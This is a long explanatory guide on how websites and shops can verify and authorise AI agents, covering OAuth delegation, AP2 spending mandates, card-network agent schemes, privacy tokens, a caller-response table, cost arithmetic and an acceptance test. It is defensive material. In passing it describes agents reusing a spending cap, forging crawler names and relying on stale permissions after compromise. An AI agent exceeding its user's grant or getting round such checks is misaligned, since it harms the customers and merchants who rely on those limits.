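| Which person is it acting for? | A sign-in with a service the shop trusts | The person may not have approved this purchase |
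| What has the person permitted? | A grant naming the agent and its limits, which the agent cannot alter | The agent may choose badly within the limits |

Many people skip all this and give the agent their password. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common pattern and objects that it destroys accountability. The shop sees only that Maria is signed in. The agent can do whatever Maria can, including changing the delivery address, and the shop's records attribute all of it to her.

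### A grant with limits and an end date

Delegation is a checkable grant by which a person or organisation lets an agent act for it within stated limits. The web already has a widely used method for this, OAuth 2.0, which lets a calendar service read someone's flights from an airline without learning the airline password. With an agent in place of the calendar, it works like this:

1. Maria signs in to the service herself. The agent never sees her password.
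2. The service shows her what the agent wants to do, and she approves some or all of it.
3. The service issues a token, a piece of data that stands for this permission and expires at a set time.
4. The agent presents the token with each request.
5. The service checks that the token is genuine, current and broad enough for the request.
6. If Maria changes her mind, she revokes the grant and the service stops accepting the token.

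This identifies the person and the permission, but an ordinary OAuth token does little to identify the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. The first is Maria's ordinary identity token, issued by a sign-in service. The second describes the agent and can include its known limitations. Maria signs the third, the delegation token, which contains the limits, an expiry time and references to the other two. Those references prevent anyone from attaching Maria's grant to a different agent. The delegation token can also include an address where a shop can check whether she has revoked it.

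How an agent is described to a service can matter as much as what it is permitted to do. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use the whole record, and the agent writes a diagnosis without having understood a specialist's video. With information about this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

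An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies one from a log file can use it until it expires. NIST's post names several additions to OAuth, finished or in progress, that deal with this and related weaknesses:

- Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key. The agent has to show that it holds the key, so a stolen copy of the token is useless by itself.
- Rich Authorization Requests replace a broad permission such as "place orders" with a detailed one such as "one order from this shop, up to $90".
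- Transaction Tokens carry the original permission along a chain of agents and services, so that each can pass on less authority than it received but not more.
- Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), an IETF project, covers the identity of the running software itself.

Someone still has to write the agent's limits. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("draft a financial report") from limits on resources (a particular folder or database). They recommend building on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce a list of resources without interpreting anything. A language model can translate the user's plain-language instructions into such a list, but the user should review the result. South and colleagues do not consider plain-language limits reliable enough to use alone.

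### Two lamps and a cap of $90

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies these ideas to shopping. Its specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls the signed grants mandates. Suppose Maria asks the agent to buy two desk lamps from the shop for at most $90, delivery included, and then goes to work. In simplified form, her grant contains:

```
Agent's public key:  7f3a...c1
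Goods:               desk lamps, at most 2
Payee:               shop.example
Total:               at most $90.00
Expires:             9 October 2026, 18:00 UTC
```

The purchase then runs as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one about the goods and one about the payment. "Open" means that they set limits without naming a particular basket.
2. An approval screen shows Maria the limits, and she approves them there. AP2 forbids this screen to depend on a language model.
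3. The agent fills a basket with two lamps at $38 each. Delivery costs $9, so the total is $85. The shop signs this checkout and sends it to the agent.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which contain a checksum of the shop's checkout. Its key is the one named in Maria's grant.
5. The company that holds Maria's card details compares the payment mandates with the limits and releases a payment credential for this checkout.
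6. The shop confirms that the checksum matches the checkout it signed and that the basket satisfies the limits on the goods. Its payment processor takes the $85, and each side returns a receipt.

If delivery had cost $16, the total would have been $92, and the check in step 5 would have failed regardless of the agent's reasons. AP2 requires all such checks to run in ordinary deterministic code. According to the specification for UCP, the shopping protocol that AP2 works alongside, the mandate about the goods protects the business and the one about payment protects the funds. If Maria later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts together show what she approved and what the shop sold.

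The cap is weaker if the agent tries to use it twice, because two $85 baskets each satisfy a $90 limit when checked separately. AP2's rules bar the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but this relies on the agent to comply, and the same specification describes the agent as a potential attacker. The card-holding company can better enforce the rule because both payments need its approval, but it must record the first before it approves the second. The more general protocol proposed in *Provable Authority* (2026) does this by reserving the amount against the total limit before issuing a single-use credential. The paper also cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2.

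Another weakness is that Maria may not sign the mandate herself. AP2 lets a shop accept mandates signed with the user's own credential, but also mandates it trusts because the agent's provider is on an approved list. In the second case, the shop has the provider's signed statement that Maria agreed. The provider can be held to that statement, but it is still a claim about what Maria wanted.

The mandates also don't show that the agent chose well. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues write that the protocols "sign the transaction and not the decision that led to it", so an order for a lamp with the wrong plug would pass every check. Their study also suggests that agents will often struggle to plan within a spending cap, since the full price could be worked out from the published terms at only 18 of the 330 online stores they assessed. With AP2, the agent at least receives a signed total before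 it commits any money.

### What the card networks let a shop check

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on recognising the agent. According to VentureBeat, Visa first vets an agent and gives it its own signing key. When the agent visits a shop, it signs its request and sends information about its intent, the customer and, optionally, payment. In Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop's main task is to rebuild the signed text and check it with the agent's public key, using the same web standard as Web Bot Auth.

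Visa states that a shop can use the agent's signature to verify both that the agent is legitimate and that it has the user's permission. The signature does show that the agent is legitimate, but it doesn't by itself prove permission, because the key belongs to the agent. If an agent signs "Maria wants these lamps", the shop has no signature from Maria, only evidence that a company vetted by Visa vouches for the statement, which is useful if the statement turns out to be false.

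In Mastercard's Agent Pay, a content delivery network checks the agent's Web Bot Auth signature when the agent reaches the shop's site, so the shop installs nothing. At checkout, the agent enters a special token in the ordinary card fields, according to Mastercard's framework for merchants. The payments company Eco reports that each token belongs to one agent and has limits per session and per merchant. A thief could therefore do much less with a stolen token than with a card number.

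In 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, a record of what the customer authorised. Mastercard developed it with Google and aligned it with AP2. If the customer is present, the record confirms that they approved the basket. If the agent is acting alone, the record gives the shop enough information to decide whether to ask for another confirmation, according to The Paypers, a payments news site.

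| Scheme | Who signs or issues what | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | The shop signs the checkout. The customer or a trusted agent provider signs the limits. An agent acting alone signs the final purchase. | The basket is the one it offered and fits the limits |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests | Visa approved the agent, and nobody has altered the request |
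| Mastercard's Agent Pay | The agent signs its requests, and Mastercard's system issues a card token for that agent | Mastercard approved the agent, and the token is valid for this purchase |

It is hard to tell how much anyone uses these schemes, because none of the three companies appears to have published a count of completed purchases. Agent Pay has the widest announced availability. According to Eco, Mastercard piloted it with Citi and US Bank customers in September 2025 and extended it to all US Mastercard cardholders that November, but a cardholder who could use an agent may never have done so. Visa introduced its protocol in October 2025 and was still getting businesses ready a year later. Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026) reported in November that Visa had opened its preparation programme to merchants and payment companies.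 A few days later, PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) covered a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for agents. AP2 is at version 0.2, and its specification leaves agent-to-agent delegation and dispute handling for later.

A shop probably can't wait for one scheme to win. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) expects several to survive, and *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports an effort to connect some of them. Agents may also be refused before they can present a mandate. Three of the four large merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined closely refused the researchers' openly declared clients at the page showing the offer.

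### Proofs about the device or the person

Some sites need some assurance that a real device or a real person is involved, but don't need to know who Maria is. Three kinds of proof offer that assurance.

Hardware attestation relies on a chip that holds a private key and does not release it. The manufacturer vouches for the key, and the chip signs a statement about the device, such as that it is a genuine phone running unmodified software. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft proposal for registering agents, gives its highest trust tier to agents with such hardware and a lower one to those that run purely in software. The hardware makes a key hard to steal but has no bearing on whether the agent behaves well, so the word "trust" overstates what the tier shows.

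Anonymous tokens let a visitor show a site that they passed an earlier check. In Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, an issuer first checks the visitor, for example through hardware attestation or a puzzle. The visitor's browser then disguises a random number and sends it to the issuer, which signs it without seeing the original. The browser removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid. The number and its signature form a token that the browser can later give to a site. The site can verify the signature, but the site and the issuer cannot use the token to work out which visitor received it.

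An issuer gives someone a personhood credential after confirming that they are a real person who doesn't already have one. The holder can then prove to a site that they have a credential without revealing which one. This limits how many accounts one person can open.

| Proof | What it proves | What it reveals | What an agent on the user's computer can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A genuine device or protected key took part | Often the type of device, sometimes an identifier | Use it, since the device is genuine |
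| Anonymous token | The visitor passed an issuer's check earlier | Which issuer, and what kind of check | Spend tokens that the browser has stored |
| Personhood credential | The holder is a person whom the issuer has checked | Ideally nothing else | Present it whenever the software allows this without asking the user |

The last column is a problem for anyone hoping to keep agents out with these proofs. An agent in Maria's own browser, like the Comet assistant that Amazon sued over, uses her device, stored tokens and open sessions. The proofs are all valid, but they identify Maria or her laptop rather than whoever is choosing what to click. NIST's post likewise says that agents running under a person's local account can impersonate the user.

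A site can check that somebody is present by asking for a fingerprint or a touch on a security key. This doesn't show what the person thought they were approving, unless the device displays the action on a screen the agent can't control. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for sign-in keys, is looking at giving agents separate credentials tied to their users' identities. NIST describes that work as early.

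South and colleagues propose combining proof of personhood with delegation instead of using it to exclude agents. A social network that checks its users' ages could admit an agent with a grant from a verified user and hold that user responsible for it. This would have given Moltbook the link between agents and human owners that it advertised, but it would not have shown whether an agent or its owner had written a post.

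Critics worry that all such proofs threaten anonymous reading. If sites start requiring a credential to view a page, people without a recent phone or official papers would lose access, and a central sign-in service could record every site a person visits. Defenders answer that a proof need not identify anyone. Anonymous tokens hide the visitor's identity, and South and colleagues point to credentials that let a user disclose one attribute, such as being over 18, and withhold the rest. AP2 similarly requires the agent to show a shop only the limits the purchase depends on.

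The defenders have a good answer on tracking but a weaker one on exclusion, because an issuer still decides who gets a token, however private the token is afterwards. A site that cannot link a visitor's tokens also cannot use them to block one person who misbehaves or lends their credential to a scraper. The objection is strongest where people only want to read, and weaker for a purchase like Maria's, because she has to give the shop an address for the lamps anyway.

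### NIST's work on agent identity

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked for comments on a possible NIST project. Their questions included how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to set minimal permissions for software whose actions nobody can fully predict. They proposed to work from existing standards, including OAuth. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

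NIST has since published advice piecemeal. In an August post, it recommended giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it, with short-lived and narrow permissions. In September, it finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens (NIST, 2026). The practical guide promised in the February paper does not exist yet. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, shows that in November the project was still collecting comments and planning the demonstration.

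That guide will first help companies that run agents on their own systems, where they can issue the credentials and set the permissions. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial project but said later stages could cover public-facing ones. The initial project therefore doesn't cover a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent. For now, the shop has to rely on the payment schemes, its own customer accounts, or both.

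## Choosing a response to each caller and testing it

A shop has to respond to a stranger's agent even when it can't check everything it would like to know. A false name does no harm on a request for the opening hours, but it could cause irreparable loss on a request to delete an account. For each control that the audit found, the owner can choose a response based on what the caller has shown about itself and what it is asking to do.

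### Four kinds of caller, three kinds of action

- A proved caller has a valid signature or connects from an address on its operator's current list.
- A declared but unproved caller gives an AI name that the owner cannot check, or the check gave no clear result.
- An undeclared but probably automated caller gives a browser's name, but its fingerprint or behaviour suggests software.
- A caller is proved false if a fresh check contradicts the name it gives.

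In the table, the "ordinary limit" is the number of requests the site allows any unknown browser. Costly or bulk use includes copying a whole catalogue or running thousands of slow searches. Irreversible changes include dispatching an order and deleting an account.

| Caller | Reading public pages | Costly or bulk use | Irreversible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Allow, with a limit for each operator. If one overloads the site, the owner knows whom to slow down. | Allow up to an agreed quota or price. The owner can bill or suspend the operator. | Allow only with permission for this action. A proved name does not show that the customer agreed. |
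| Declared but unproved | Allow at the ordinary limit. A forger gains nothing that it could not get as a browser. | Keep the ordinary limit and offer more in return for proof. Extra access for a name alone would attract forgers. | Refuse until the caller supplies proof and permission. Anyone can send the name, and nobody can undo the result. |
| Undeclared but probably automated | Allow at the ordinary limit, or queue the visitor when the site is busy. It may be a person. | Ask for a login or payment. People can supply these too, so a wrong guess does less harm. | Require a login and a confirmation that an agent cannot give by itself. A person would need permission too. |
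| Proved false | Refuse the request. Ordinary visitors do not use a crawler's name. | Refuse, and remove any exemption tied to the name alone. The caller probably lied to get it. | Refuse and alert someone. The caller may try again under another name. |

A site can accept a caller's claimed identity for public reading because the same ordinary limit applies whatever name the caller gives. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* lists exemptions from rate limits as one thing attackers gain by forging AI names, and the table gives no such exemption without proof. A per-address limit won't stop a scraper that uses hundreds of addresses, so the owner may also need a cap on total load. That cap should cover all visitors who haven't proved their identity, whether or not they use an AI name.

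When a request's signature identifies only a platform, *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 Cloudflare announcement by Lee and Becker, proposes that the platform name its customer in a header called Forwarded. The shop should still treat the customer's identity as unproved, but because the signature proves who the platform is, the shop can hold the platform responsible if the header is false.

The column for irreversible changes keeps authentication and authorisation apart. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends this separation in its *Authorization Cheat Sheet*. The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and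 reversibility, and to require human approval for high-impact ones. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should also supply fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call.

The proof has to be fresh. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company checks a customer-support agent's permissions only when the agent starts. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent keeps relying on the old "allow" decision to reach account functions. The agencies wrote for organisations that run their own agents, but a shop dealing with a stranger's agent has the same problem. It should check permission when the order arrives, even if the agent proved its identity ten minutes earlier.

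TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports similar advice from researchers. They recommend "zero trust" for requests that change something, which means the site checks each request as if it came from a stranger. They suggest stronger CAPTCHAs as one method, but solving a CAPTCHA does not show that a customer agreed to an order.

For callers that are probably automated, the owner has to consider the people a detector flags by mistake. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe several responses that Cloudflare planned for late 2026. A site could answer suspected bots at random, trap unauthorised ones in a maze of generated pages, or give them fake prices. The reasoning is that if a site always returns the same refusal, a bot's developer can learn what triggers it. But a customer who wrongly received a fake price would have a serious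 complaint, and a developer who made an honest mistake could learn nothing from random answers. Cloudflare also planned a queue for useful bots, which suits these callers better because a person in the queue still gets the page.

### A truthful name should not cost the caller anything

The table is designed so that a caller that declares itself truthfully never gets less access than it would by staying silent. Otherwise, callers would have a reason to stay silent, and the owner would lose a name it could use to limit or contact the operator. An honest agent without proof gets the ordinary limit, which is what it would get by passing for a browser. If a detector would have caught it posing as one, it is better off declaring itself.

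Many sites break the rule, as the refusals in the PARALLAX study showed. Chen and colleagues also asked AI models to answer questions from 38 pages that had refused an agent. The share of answers that differed materially from those based on the real page was 83 to 100 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than ordinary changes between two visits would explain. The refusal therefore also affects the person who asked the question.

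The owner cannot tell a truthful but unproved name from a forged one, so any leniency toward an honest agent also helps a forger. With the responses in the table, however, the forger gets only what it could have had by claiming to be Chrome. An outdated address list can also break the rule, so an owner who can't keep the lists current should treat a mismatch as unproved, not as proved false.

The rule fails when an owner wants to refuse all AI use. If a publisher turns away every agent, including those with proof, honest agents lose access while one that hides gets the articles until the publisher detects it. Cloudflare's defaults for domains that join from 15 September 2026 have this effect on pages with advertisements, where they block training crawlers and agents acting for a user, even those Cloudflare has verified. Lee and Becker argue that an advertisement is a sign that the owner meant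 a person to see the page. That is a reasonable guess, but blocking agents because of it conflicts with their hope for a web where honesty "earns you more access, not less". According to Cloudflare's *Block AI bots*, the settings also cover unverified bots in the same categories, but this removes the advantage of hiding only for bots that Cloudflare can recognise.

The publisher can satisfy the rule by requiring an account from everyone, since an agent then gains nothing by hiding. If it keeps its articles open to anonymous readers, refusing callers by name works only on those that identify themselves truthfully. Refusing an AI company's own crawlers may also fail to keep articles out of that company's product. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique markers to trace which visitors supplied pages to chatbots, and linked pages that reached Claude to Bravebot, a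 third party's search crawler. Other systems used scrapers with generic names.

Bad conduct justifies another exception. If pricebot proves its identity and then overloads the shop, the shop may block it, even though pricebot would have kept its access longer by claiming to be a browser. Without this exception, an operator that gained access by identifying itself honestly could never lose it. The rule should therefore forbid penalties only for the declaration itself, so that the owner can still penalise what the caller does.

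Anonymous reading is a harder case. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should identify themselves and the people they act for, but recognises the difficulty when a person could have read the same page anonymously. An agent that names its user gets the same page but gives up the user's privacy, which is a real loss even if the site counts it as equal access. For public pages, the site should ask at most who operates the agent, not who its user is. The paper also argues that platforms should disclose what they block and why, which would at least let an honest operator know in advance how identifying itself will affect its access.

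### What each policy costs

The right check also depends on money. Suppose a large shop gets 100,000 requests a day under AI names and gives those names fuller access to its catalogue. All the figures here are invented:

- 2 per cent of the requests are forged, which makes 2,000 forged and 98,000 genuine.
- Letting in a forged request costs $0.02 on average, and refusing a genuine one costs $0.01 in lost sales.
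- The address check misses 1 per cent of forged requests and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of genuine ones.
- Agents sign 20 per cent of the genuine requests, and the signature check makes no mistakes.
- Either check costs $5 a day to run.

| Policy | Forged requests let in | Genuine requests refused | Running cost | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust names | 2,000 × $0.02 = $40.00 | None | None | $40.00 |
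| Check addresses | 20 × $0.02 = $0.40 | 980 × $0.01 = $9.80 | $5.00 | $15.20 |
| Require signatures | None | 78,400 × $0.01 = $784.00 | $5.00 | $789.00 |

Checking addresses is the cheapest policy here, but whether it costs less than trusting names depends on the share of requests that are forged. If only 0.5 per cent were forged, trusting names would cost $10.00 a day and checking addresses $15.05. The two policies cost the same at about 0.75 per cent. Measured forgery rates fall on both sides of that figure, so the shop would have to measure its own.

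Requiring signatures is expensive in the example because most genuine agents do not sign. If each forged request costs $0.02, requiring signatures becomes the cheapest policy only when about 99 per cent of genuine requests are signed. A much higher cost of forgery also makes requiring signatures the cheapest policy. If each forged request cost $100, perhaps because the name gave access to customer accounts, trusting names would cost $200,000 a day, checking addresses $2,014.80 and requiring signatures still $789. Requiring signatures becomes cheaper than checking addresses at about $39 per forged request. This is why, in the table, a claim is enough for public reading but irreversible changes require proof.

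The shop could also accept either a matching address or a valid signature. If 20 per cent of the 980 wrongly refused requests had signatures, this would save $1.96 a day, less than the $5 it costs to run the second check. It would save more if agents without listed addresses were the most likely to sign, as small operators might be.

The cost of each policy also depends on how the shop treats callers that fail the check. Suppose it applies the ordinary limit to them instead of refusing them, and that this reduces the loss on a genuine request to $0.001 while still denying forgers the fuller access. The address policy then costs $6.38 a day and the signature policy $83.40.

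Average cost is a poor guide to rare, severe losses. An average of $0.02 per forged request could mean a small loss on each of the day's 2,000 forged requests, or a $40 loss on one and nothing on the other 1,999. If a rare loss could put the shop out of business, its owner should require proof even when another policy costs less on average.

### An acceptance test

A control can fail unnoticed because the people who check a site usually open it in a browser. *Your Bot Protection Is Refusing The Agents You Are Courting* (Lane, 2026) describes a documentation page that returned 24,154 bytes to a client that sent Chrome's name and a 4,572-byte refusal to one that sent a tool's default name. Uptime monitors often send a browser's name too, so they report that everything works.

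To test a control, the owner needs a copy of the site, a small test agent, and a domain on which to publish the agent's public key. The owner registers the agent with the control and sends requests to the copy from machines outside the site's own network. Every machine, name and key in the test belongs to the owner. In this example the control checks signatures:

| What the owner sends | Expected result for a public page | Expected result for a test order |
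|---|---|---|
| No claim: a browser's name | The page, at the ordinary limit | Refused until a customer logs in and confirms |
| True claim without proof | The same page and limit | Refused |
| True claim with a valid signature | The page, at the agreed limit | Refused without a customer's permission, accepted with it |
| False claim: the test agent's name with a signature from another key | Refused | Refused, with an alert |
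| Expired proof: a signature past its expiry time | The page, at the ordinary limit | Refused |

If a caller that makes a true claim without proof is allowed less than one that makes no claim, the site breaks the design rule. If a caller with a false claim or expired proof gets the agreed limit, the control still accepts a name without valid proof. An expired signature counts as unproved rather than false, because the agent's clock may be wrong. For a control that checks addresses, the equivalent test uses an address that the owner has just removed from the test agent's list. This also shows how long the control keeps an old copy of the list.

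The owner should carry out the test in this order:

1. Request the page twice under a browser's name, to see how much it changes by itself.
2. Send the other requests in random order, with one more browser request among them.
3. Request a page that does not exist, as Lane recommends. If the answer is a refusal, the owner is seeing the filter and not the site.
4. Compare the status codes, the text of the pages and any change in the order database.
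5. Go over the ordinary limit under each name to find out when the site slows the caller down.
6. Accept one test order, withdraw the customer's permission and send another. If the site accepts the second, it is relying on a stale decision.

The repeated browser requests prevent false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that a simple comparison flags 7.2 per cent of sites by chance, because page content such as advertisements and headlines changes between visits. If the browser requests fail too, the site may be down, and the owner should discard that run.

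Ready-made tools can do some of this testing. squirrelscan's *Blocking AI agents at the edge* describes an audit that fetches a home page as a browser, as GPTBot and as Claude-User. It reports a probable block if a request under an AI name gets a success code but less than a fifth of the content the browser got, so it catches refusals that a check of the status code alone would miss. However, it rates a refusal of Claude-User as its most serious finding, even though the tool is forging that name and a site that checks addresses should refuse it. Testing how a site treats the real fetcher requires a request through Anthropic's own product.

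squirrelscan advises repeating its audit after any change to the firewall, delivery network or bot-management settings. The owner should also repeat the full test on a schedule, perhaps weekly, because an operator's address list or an intermediary's default can change when nobody at the site has touched anything.

### Signs of failure in the logs

Between tests, the logs can reveal a failing control. The most useful signs are these:

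- A crawler's name requests files that hold passwords or keys. GreyNoise recommends an alert for any such request, since no real crawler has a reason to make one. The owner should find out whether the server returned the file.
- A supposed crawler never fetches robots.txt. Real crawlers keep a copy, so the owner should look at several days of traffic. Some user-triggered fetchers skip the file as a matter of policy.
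- Address mismatches for one operator jump overnight while its total traffic stays level. The operator has probably changed its addresses and the site's list is out of date.
- No request ever gets the result "could not be determined". The software may be recording failed lookups as verified or forged.
- Declared AI traffic falls just after a new block, and browser traffic with the same fingerprint rises. Some callers have probably stopped giving their names.
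- A proved agent gets refusals on pages that browsers can open. Unless the owner chose this, an intermediary's default may be overriding the site's own rule.
- The site accepts the same signature twice, or completes an order with no current permission on record. The site should suspend that action until someone finds the cause.

These signs are useful only if the logs are accurate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend preventing agents from writing to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. The site should also record, in separate fields, the name the caller gave, the result of the check and the action the site allowed. If the log contains only "ClaudeBot, allowed", nobody can later tell whether the site verified the name.
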